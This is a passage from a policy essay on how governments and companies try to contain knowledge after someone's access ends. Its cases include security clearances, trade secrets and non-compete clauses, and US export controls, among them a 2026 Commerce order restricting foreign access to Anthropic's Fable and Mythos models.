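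Zuckert considered letting the contract lapse but decided that this would only postpone the problem, since some other agency would soon ask whether Oppenheimer could see its secrets. The formal decision closed every route to secrets at once, whereas Rabi's approach left each office to decide for itself. That advantage was real but modest. Los Alamos could have stopped the reports by deciding that a man who gave six days' advice in two years had no need to know.

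The benefit also depended on how likely Oppenheimer was to leak. Smyth (1954), the lone dissenter in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had ever divulged a secret, although security officers had watched him, checked his mail and noted his conversations for much of eleven years. Smyth thought that a man who protected the secrets "in his hands and his head" had shown the regard for security that mattered. The majority refused to trust Oppenheimer's discretion, but it's hard to see how they could have avoided relying on it, since the safety of everything he already knew still depended on it after the vote.

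In *Oppenheimer*, the historian Wellerstein (2022) calls the motive for the case a sham and the hearing unfair, but doubts that Oppenheimer met the security standards of 1954 or would meet today's. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's work, vacated the decision in December 2022 because it found that the Commission had broken its own rules. Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years, so the department could restore his standing, which depends on what other people recognise, but not his access.

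### Protection, punishment and signal

Senior officials have often kept their clearances after leaving government, partly so that their successors can consult them. Ending such a clearance protects secrets if the former official would otherwise have kept receiving them. It can also be a penalty or a public message, and recent presidents have given reason to suspect both motives.

In August 2018 President Trump announced that he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and one of his sharpest critics. In his March 2025 *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information*, Trump (2025) declared that access for a list of people was "no longer in the national interest". The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and "any other member" of Biden's family. It also included Letitia James and Alvin Bragg, New York prosecutors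 who had brought cases against Trump. KPBS (2025) reported that critics saw the move as retaliation for Biden's 2021 decision to deny Trump access.

A practical way to tell whether revoking a clearance protects secrets or punishes the person is to ask which future secrets the order keeps from them. It could keep quite a few from a former president, who might otherwise receive briefings. It probably keeps almost none from James and Bragg, because state prosecutors seldom need classified information in their work. An order that covers a whole family can't rest on a judgement about each member's reliability.

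The next month's order is even harder to explain as protection. It concerned Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticised Trump anonymously from inside the first administration. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump suspended the clearances of Taylor and of people at institutions associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania, pending a review. The fact sheet accused Taylor of mishandling his position, and an accusation of leaking would be a proper reason to stop his access, but it would not justify stopping a colleague's access just because they work at the same university.

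Revoking a clearance can hurt former officials even when it protects no secrets, because many of them need an active clearance for their later jobs. Grey Dynamics' *Security Clearance as Political Weapon* describes the damage to their livelihoods and reputations. In The Cipher Brief's *A Very Personal Take on Threats to Strip Security Clearances*, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency argues that officials should never use clearances as an incentive or disincentive. There is a security reason for that view as well as a moral one, because the state depends on the goodwill of people whose memories it can't control, and punitive revocations reduce that goodwill.

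### When the secret has already gone

If an agency believes that someone has passed secrets on, it withdraws the clearance and carries out a damage assessment to work out what the person could have seen, what probably reached the other side, and which of those secrets still matter. Then it changes whatever it can, which may mean replacing codes, rewriting plans, or moving an agent whose name has leaked.

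John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967. The most valuable were key lists, which gave the settings that let the Navy's cipher machines decode each day's messages. Walker lost his access when he retired in 1976, but he kept selling secrets by recruiting people who still had theirs, including his friend Jerry Whitworth and his son. The FBI arrested him in 1985. The Navy could make any unused stolen keys worthless by issuing new ones, but it couldn't stop the Soviets from reading old messages they had recorded. It also had to assume that they had learned a great deal about how American ships operated.

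*John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) recounts how the physicist John Wheeler lost a classified document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington in January 1953. The FBI investigated, but Physics Today's *Wheeler, Oppenheimer, and a fateful train ride* reports that nobody knows what happened to the six pages. If a foreign government did get them, the United States could not have replaced the secret as it could a leaked key, because a hydrogen bomb works the same way whoever knows about it.

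Some of the damage is to other people's trust in the agency, which it can't repair by changing a code. In the Snepp case, Admiral Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, testified that several sources had stopped working with the agency in the previous six to nine months and that foreign services were questioning whether to keep sharing information. He blamed Snepp's book and others like it. Justice Stevens doubted this, suggesting that the allies might have been worried about leaks of classified material, which Snepp's book didn't contain.

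### How far the comparison with AI users holds

The government investigates people before it clears them and can usually take them to court. Most users of a hosted AI model have given the provider little more than an email address and a means of payment, and many live outside the provider's country. They have agreed to the terms of service, but nobody has asked them to keep the model's answers secret for life, which would be absurd for ordinary answers. The provider therefore has very little power over a user after closing their account.

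A former official usually does harm by telling someone a secret, so a promise not to disclose it addresses the main risk, but a former AI user can do harm alone by using what the model supplied. Laws against hacking or making weapons still apply to that user, but they apply equally to people who never had an account.

Providers have an advantage over a spy agency because they may hold a record of every answer they gave. Walker's investigators had to reconstruct what he had sold, but a provider with logs like those Anthropic kept for Fable can skip that step. Its options then depend on the kind of knowledge, as they did in the cases of Walker and Wheeler. A list of software flaws loses most of its value once the makers repair them, much like an old key, while a working recipe for a toxin would remain just as dangerous.

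Vetted-access programmes come closer to the clearance system. Providers chose the organisations in Project Glasswing and the researchers in the invitation-only level of OpenAI's cyber programme, know who they are, and can contact them after cutting off their access. These participants also have reputations and contracts to lose. But a provider can't bring criminal charges, and when it admits an organisation, individual employees hold the knowledge and may leave. Their employer may have a trade-secret claim against them, but the provider would have to rely on the employer to pursue it.

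The closest match is probably the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks. Everyone using the model there should already have a clearance and have signed the non-disclosure agreement, so if an answer contains classified information, they must still protect it after the model is removed. The government can hold them to that duty because it cleared them before they used Claude.

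## Can a company keep what a departing employee knows?

A company that loses an engineer to a rival has less power than a government that withdraws a clearance. The company can close the engineer's accounts and take back the laptop, but the engineer is usually leaving to do similar work elsewhere. A lifelong promise of secrecy is also harder to enforce, because the engineer can use a secret at the new job without disclosing it. Judges therefore have to decide which knowledge the old employer can claim, and how to protect it without stopping the engineer from earning a living.

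### Trade secrets and general skill

When a worker leaves, the employer keeps its trade secrets, and the worker keeps the general skill that comes from training and practice in a trade. A trade secret is information, such as a formula or a customer list, that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A chip engineer may take a talent for diagnosing faulty wafers to any other company, but not the last employer's exact recipe for making wafers.

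Lawyers can apply this distinction to documents one at a time, but it's much harder to apply to memory. Suppose an engineer spends two years discovering that a promising process never works. At the next company, the engineer will steer colleagues away from it, perhaps without recalling where the hunch came from. The old employer paid for that result and may regard it as a secret, but the engineer regards it as experience.

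In 2018, Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court said that even well-meaning employees can hardly separate what they already knew from what a former employer taught them, according to Lü (呂, 2026) in *不可避免揭露原則於我國實務之發展*, a Taiwanese judge's survey of court rulings. Lü also describes a company that sold bread from vans and sued a former driver for starting the same business in the same area. The company argued that the driver couldn't help using knowledge from the job. It lost because the court held that its sales route was not a trade secret.

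### Blocking the job

If nobody can separate the old employer's secrets from the rest of what an employee knows, a court can still keep the employee out of a job that would use those secrets. The reasoning, which American lawyers call inevitable disclosure, is that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee will rely on the secrets even while trying not to. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the full opinion.

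William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had annual revenues of more than $500 million. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's own sports drink. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but, as Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) points out, had not agreed to stay away from competitors. Redmond knew how PepsiCo would set its prices in 1995 and where it planned to spend extra money against rivals. PepsiCo feared that he would help plan Quaker's year already knowing PepsiCo's plans, though it did not accuse Quaker of stealing a drink formula.

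The appeals court agreed, and compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the other team "playbook in hand". It held that PepsiCo was protecting particular plans rather than the general skills Redmond had acquired at the company. Employers had lost two earlier cases because they could show only that skilled people were taking their skills elsewhere. The court upheld an order that barred Redmond from the new job through May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets.

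Both Redmond's knowledge and his conduct counted against him. After accepting Quaker's offer, he told his superiors that he was still deciding. The trial judge concluded that Redmond could not be trusted in a situation where the only practical check would be his own word. The appeals court let that finding stand, though it thought he might only have been seeking leverage in negotiations. An honest employee who knew the same things might therefore have kept the job at Quaker.

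State courts have never agreed on the doctrine. Lü cites a federal court in Oregon that in 2019 counted 17 states for it, five against it (including California) and 28 unclear. Congress was more cautious in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over trade secrets in federal court. Under the text in University of Iowa Pressbooks' *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge may not prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows".

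In 2023 a company argued in a federal court in Illinois, the state whose law had favoured PepsiCo, that its former employee could not avoid using remembered information. Applying the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the court wanted concrete evidence that the person had disclosed the information or was very likely to use it. But the Act does not replace state law, so a company can still make this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, in a state that accepts it.

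### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause avoids most of the dispute over what a departing employee knows. The employee agrees not to work for a competitor for a set period, often a year or two, so the employer has to prove little more than where the person now works. This also makes the clause crude, since it can keep a worker who knows no secrets from taking a job with a competitor.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, issued a rule banning almost all non-compete clauses. The rule would have ended thirty million existing contracts, according to Ferguson and Holyoak's *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). A district court blocked it, finding that the FTC had no authority to make the rule. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026. State law now decides whether a clause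 is valid, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions*, although the FTC can still challenge unfair clauses case by case. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses.

In 1985 Michigan repealed an old ban on non-compete clauses, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce non-competes. After the repeal, job mobility among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states. The drop was larger among inventors whose skills were specific to their employer or to a narrow technical field.

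Those are probably the people companies most want to keep, so the clauses seem to work on the intended group. But after an 8 percent fall, most of the movement continued. The study measured how often people moved, not how much knowledge they took with them, and patent records can reveal a move only if the inventor patents again.

### How Liang Mong-song reached Samsung

Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC, Taiwan's largest contract chipmaker, and became one of its senior research directors. He worked on FinFET, an energy-saving transistor design that TSMC had been developing for years. He resigned in February 2009 after losing out on a promotion, and agreed not to work for a competitor for two years. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) reports that TSMC withheld 738,000 of his shares, worth more than NT$100 million, to hold him to this promise.

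Six months later Liang was a visiting professor at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, which is part of the Samsung Group. He spent 340 of the next 630 days in the country, although he taught only one three-hour class a week. A law firm working for TSMC later found that he had been teaching at Samsung's corporate university, inside a factory complex, where his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. Liang assured TSMC that he would not join Samsung, and TSMC paid him for the shares. In July 2011, two months after the last payment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI chip division.

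When TSMC took Liang to court, Lü explains, a judge first refused an interim order because TSMC had not shown a breach during the two years of the non-compete. The trial court then forbade Liang to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff. It let him keep the job because his non-compete had expired, and it thought that a ban until the end of 2015 would in effect extend it.

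The appeal court went further in May 2014 and barred Liang from working for Samsung in any capacity until 31 December 2015. It found that he might already have used TSMC's secrets, or was at least highly likely to, and that only a ban could protect them. But it declined to adopt inevitable disclosure as a general rule because it thought the rule could restrict workers too much. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) calls it the first Taiwanese ruling to bar a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete had expired.

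By then the ban had only four months left. In January 2015, eight months after the appeal court's ruling, Chen still described Liang as working at Samsung's research headquarters in Seoul. Samsung had begun mass-producing its new FinFET chips the month before, at least six months ahead of TSMC's comparable ones. TSMC eventually won almost everything it had asked for, but Samsung had already gained the lead TSMC feared.

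### How much did his employers owe to him?

TSMC's main evidence about Samsung came from outside experts who compared the companies' chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's technology originally came from IBM, and one older generation of its chips looked like IBM's. Later generations looked more and more like TSMC's, and seven key process areas were nearly identical. An executive at a large chip-design company told Chen that Samsung could not have caught up so quickly unless someone had passed on know-how.

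The likeness is suggestive, but it doesn't show how Samsung learned to make the chips. Samsung could have examined TSMC's products under the same microscopes. But manufacturing a structure reliably by the million is harder than seeing it, and someone with Liang's experience would help most with the manufacturing. He also had five former TSMC colleagues with him, IBM's technology to build on, and Samsung's money and factories. Liang probably helped Samsung make the chips sooner, though it could have managed without him, and nobody outside Samsung can say how much sooner.

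Samsung's lead didn't last either. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, promised that TSMC would catch up the following year, and it made all the main processors for Apple's 2016 iPhones. What Liang had learned by 2009 could help Samsung catch up with TSMC, but TSMC's engineers had kept learning after he left.

In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, and by 2023 it was making a more advanced 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones without the most advanced manufacturing equipment. TSMC had reached comparable stages roughly four or five years earlier. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020 (he then stayed on), Liang described leading a team of more than 2,000 engineers. SMIC's technology had also been close to TSMC's long before he arrived. About ten years before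 Chen's article, TSMC sued SMIC after finding that SMIC's products were nearly identical to its own, and won.

Liang joined SMIC more than eight years after he left TSMC, so any TSMC recipe he remembered was several generations old. His knowledge of Samsung's processes was more recent. But much of his value to SMIC was probably his judgement about how to get a new process working in a factory, which is a general skill that an order protecting trade secrets could not have kept from SMIC.

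Some companies gain more knowledge from hiring than others do. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones, looking for signs that the new employer had drawn on the old one's knowledge. This was more likely when the new employer was less tied to its own established methods, and when the engineer brought expertise far from the new employer's own and worked outside its core technologies. Liang fits this pattern poorly, because he worked on technology at the core of both Samsung's and SMIC's chipmaking. The study is limited evidence about secrets, since anyone can read a patent, but it suggests that a new employee can help a company start using knowledge that was already public.

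### Copied files leave a trail

The clearest court victory over the theft of an AI company's secrets involved copied files. In May 2022, Google software engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential material about the company's AI supercomputers. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account, then downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He had meanwhile founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. Prosecutors could show the jury which pages he took and when, and in January 2026 the jury convicted him on 14 counts.

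*Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help China's government or knew that he would. The seven counts of trade-secret theft stood, though the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on an investment firm and three entities tied to it.

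Legal action was slow even with a clear trail. Ding was arrested in March 2024, nearly two years after he began copying, which gave him enough time to read two thousand pages.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files while still working there, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The inspection could find copied files, and the work ban also limited his use of anything he remembered.

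xAI then sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to file a new one, because it described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI. A download log can show what a person took, but it can't show what the next employer did with it.

A court can do more about files than about memories. It can order someone to delete files and have experts search the person's devices, though a hidden copy may survive. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge order the seizure of property to stop a secret from spreading. But nobody can search a person's memory or certify that they have forgotten something. If Ding had studied the same pages at his desk and copied nothing, prosecutors would have had a much harder case, and he might still have remembered the most useful parts.

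### When a delay is enough

An order that keeps someone out of a job delays their use of what they know, but they still know it. The delay helps most when the knowledge goes out of date quickly and the order comes early. PepsiCo had both advantages. Redmond's ban began about five weeks after he accepted Quaker's offer, and by the time it ended, competitors could see many of PepsiCo's 1995 prices in the shops. TSMC, by contrast, got its ban almost three years after Liang had formally joined Samsung, and the appeal court found that the secrecy of its manufacturing methods would not quickly disappear just because technology was advancing.

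For an AI company, a few months' delay could protect an unreleased training method that rivals are about to discover. It would do much less to contain a researcher's general sense of which experiments are worth running. If the knowledge is dangerous, a delay helps only when somebody can use the time to reduce the danger, which is possible with software flaws but not with a toxin recipe.

Legal restraint also depends on the knowledge being hard to use alone. Liang needed a chip factory and a large team, which meant taking a prominent job that TSMC could ask a court to block. A former user of an AI model who has learned to find software flaws may need only a computer, in which case there is no new job to block.

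## Why do export rules treat showing a technology as exporting it?

Court orders and non-compete clauses deal with knowledge that an engineer already has, while US export law is meant to control the knowledge before it is shared. If a company in Ohio shows a Chinese engineer how it casts turbine blades for jet engines, the law can treat the conversation as an export to China, even though nothing has left the building. Lawyers call this a deemed export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the idea to two hosted AI models, and no court ruled on whether the department could do this.

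### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. Separate rules cover weapons.

To find out whether it needs a licence, the Ohio company first checks whether the information is controlled. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so a drawing, a set of furnace temperatures or spoken advice can all qualify. For most items on the control list, the rules cover only the technology peculiarly responsible for the item's sensitive performance. They don't cover general metallurgy or anything the company has already published. Courts draw a similar line between trade secrets and general skill, which is just as hard to apply to what someone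 remembers.

The company then asks whether it would be releasing the technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either of these in speech or writing. A visitor probably receives no technology by walking past the furnace, but does by reading the settings off its control panel. Giving someone a password can also require a licence if using it causes a release.

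When a company in the United States releases technology to a foreigner there, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts this as an export to the foreigner's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If an engineer grew up in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, the company sharing the technology considers only Canada. The arms-export rules are stricter and count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, refugees, and some other protected people, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

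Finally, the company looks up the technology on Commerce's control list and checks whether sending it to the engineer's country would need a licence. If it would, showing it to the engineer in Ohio needs one too. The company might need a licence to show the same furnace settings to a Chinese colleague but not to a Canadian one.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without using the list. Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce used one for the June order.

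### Why the licence has to come first

A customs officer who could stop a crate at a port can't stop an engineer from flying home with furnace settings in memory. The law therefore requires permission before the company shares the settings, while it can still withhold them. BIS can later suspend or revoke the licence, and the company must then stop teaching, but the engineer keeps whatever they have already learned. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, makes the same point about AI: "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

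The rules used to be broader. In the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, releasing technology included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States", so an engineer could release American know-how just by using it in a foreign factory. The present definition, which dates from 2016, covers only inspection and exchange. The old clause covered what former employees did with knowledge they remembered, but to enforce it BIS would have had to find out what people were doing inside foreign factories.

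A government that acts before release must also judge the danger before anyone has seen harm. Hoefer says it can restrict a technology only if it adds to what an adversary could already get elsewhere, or it can restrict any technology with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the broader test, because proof that a capability is new may arrive too late to matter. That is a fair point if the capability is scarce, but Anthropic denied that Fable's was.

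### What the law can do after a release

Export law also has tools for releases that have already happened. The government can prosecute, with prison terms of up to 20 years, impose civil fines, or take away a company's right to export. A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in the hope of a lighter penalty, and officials can use the report to see who received what and estimate the damage. Anyone who knows that an item was exported illegally needs permission to keep servicing or dealing in it. A company can stop maintaining a machine it exported illegally, and perhaps get it back, but if it shared furnace settings, it can only stop explaining them.

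J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing knowledge with his students. A small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had a US Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of drones, and it passed some of the work to Roth's laboratory. Roth let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, work with controlled data without a licence. In 2006 he also took project material on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the rules applied. The government prosecuted him under the parallel arms-export law because the research was for the Air Force.

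A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data was on the official list of munitions. The university's warning was therefore important evidence, and a professor who had never heard of the rules would have been much harder to convict. The case frightened universities into taking export rules more seriously, which may have prevented other releases, but it did not remove the knowledge the two students had gained from working on the project.

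In October 2022, BIS greatly expanded the ban on further help by requiring a licence before any "US person" could support the development or production of chips at Chinese plants that make the most advanced chips. The term covers American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to repair a Dutch machine in such a plant, even if no American technology changed hands. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS refined the limits a year later to keep American companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking while avoiding unintended effects.

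The ban cut off the part of the capability that still needed American consent, such as repairs, advice and new equipment. The Chinese engineers whom the Americans had trained remained. SMIC, where Liang Mong-song had gone, could still make its 7-nanometre chip for Huawei after the ban took effect. But SMIC had also bought equipment before the cut-off, so we can't tell from the chip how much of that success came from retained skill.

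### What official reviews found

A licence requirement works only if companies apply for licences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this in 2002. In the previous fiscal year, Commerce had approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences and rejected three. To find companies that should have applied but hadn't, Commerce had screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and picked out 160 cases for its field offices, but it could not readily say what had happened to them. It also did not screen people already in the country who were changing to a work visa.

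Three rejections needn't mean the checks were lax, because companies may not apply for someone they expect BIS to refuse. GAO's finding about the approved licences is more worrying. Commerce attached security conditions to almost all of them, such as limits on what the foreign employee could see, but its officials told GAO that staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance. BIS was therefore mostly trusting employers to control what those employees learned.

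In 2004 Commerce's inspector general criticised the nationality test because someone can acquire a new citizenship and keep close ties to the old country, and wanted BIS to consider country of birth as well. BIS suggested the change in 2005 and dropped it the next year after universities and companies objected. It then set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin.

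The committee concluded in its December 2007 report that the rule no longer served its purpose well. It thought the United States could not restrict access to large areas of science when so much good research happened elsewhere, and that BIS should concentrate on a much smaller number of technologies with serious military consequences. It also wanted officials to consider a person's wider foreign ties, not only their latest citizenship. BIS did not take that advice, as the present regulation still uses most recent citizenship or residency.

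In 2011, GAO again found weaknesses in how the government detected unlicensed releases. That February, immigration officials began requiring employers who sponsored skilled foreign workers to certify whether the job would need an export licence. This is a sensible fix because employers must consider the question before the employee starts work, though it still relies on them to answer correctly. Resources remain a problem. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS wanted Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

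### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Commerce used the language of these rules in its letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026. It demanded a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report), and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities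 gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those services. But this second power is tied to particular countries, and the order applied to foreign nationals from everywhere, including Canadians.

The bigger difficulty is whether a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received any controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that they have not. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS also has no history of treating this kind of access as an export. It has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on and BIS still posts online.

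Commerce could reply that access eventually leads to the technology, through distillation. Hoefer mentions a report that officials acted partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities this way. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which machines run. With a lot of effort, a skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that chatting with a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone could train a copy.

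The comparison works well for a foreign programmer in Chicago but less well for one in Toronto, because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States, and sending object code across the border can still be an export. But Anthropic doesn't send its users in Toronto any part of the model, so Commerce would still have to say which item had left the country.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which treats the model's answer as the export. If Fable writes working attack code for someone abroad, Anthropic has sent that person information, and the information may be "necessary" to develop or use software that the regulations already control. The government would not have to pretend that the user received the model. This argument also fits the danger better than the others, because the user would still have the attack code after Anthropic closed the account.

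It would justify a much narrower order, though. A recipe or a tax calculation isn't controlled technology, and the regulations exclude published information, so an answer that only repeated a published flaw would fall outside them too. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use would depend on whether Anthropic's filters would reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay adds that the letter never mentioned outputs. It named the two models but not the controlled items their answers might help someone build.

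Model weights fit the law most easily, because a person who receives them has the whole working technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but a year later guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described a policy of not enforcing it.

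Even an active control on weights would hardly have affected Fable's users, but it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce seems to have seen this difficulty, because when it let some organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, it also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

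A deemed-export rule for model access would also burden customers heavily. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that an employer might have to trace every internal tool that passes requests to a controlled model and check the nationality of each tool's users. To comply, a provider would have to know a user's nationality before the first prompt. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

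### What Congress and the courts did

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle part of the dispute by amending the 2018 law to let BIS control remote access to items that its regulations already cover. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June.

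Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), an announcement from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, says only that current law does not "explicitly address" remote access. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still need to show that a model, or something in it, is an item under its control.

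A court might have answered the question sooner. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, never sued, but Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, did so on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing control covered access to a model in the cloud. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm.

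Four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked whether Commerce had followed the steps that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology, such as consultation with other agencies and public notice (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one. He may be right about such letters in general, but that doesn't answer the members' question, because Commerce had also relied on the emerging-technology power, which has its own procedure.

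Commerce withdrew the order without conceding any limit on its powers. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department's notice as referring to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that the models had changed, rather than the department's view of its powers. Even if the order was lawful, it governed only future access. No export control had applied to Fable during its first three days, so the foreigners who used it then had broken no rule, Anthropic had no violation to disclose, and the law's tools for dealing with past releases did not apply.

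The administration's voluntary scheme lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored it. HSF Kramer doubts that a scheme backed by such a threat is really voluntary. Early review follows the logic of the deemed-export rule, since officials can object before any user has learned anything. But it can still miss things, as the order came three days after Fable's launch even though Anthropic had given the government a preview.

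## How far did countries get after a partner stopped sharing technology?

Governments have sometimes cut off a partner country that already had trained people, drawings and half-built factories from years of joint work. Britain lost access to the American atomic bomb project in 1946 and tested a bomb six years later. China lost its Soviet nuclear advisers in 1960 and tested a bomb four years later. Iran lost American support for its fighter jets in 1979 and kept some of them flying for more than forty years, but only by stripping others for parts.

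### Britain rebuilds a bomb from memory

Scientists in Britain, some of them refugees from fascism, led the way in arguing that an atomic bomb was feasible. From 1943 they worked on the American project as junior partners, and more than twenty of them went to Los Alamos. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, an early version had offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. The final Act covered civilian as well as military secrets, and the penalty for passing them on could be death.

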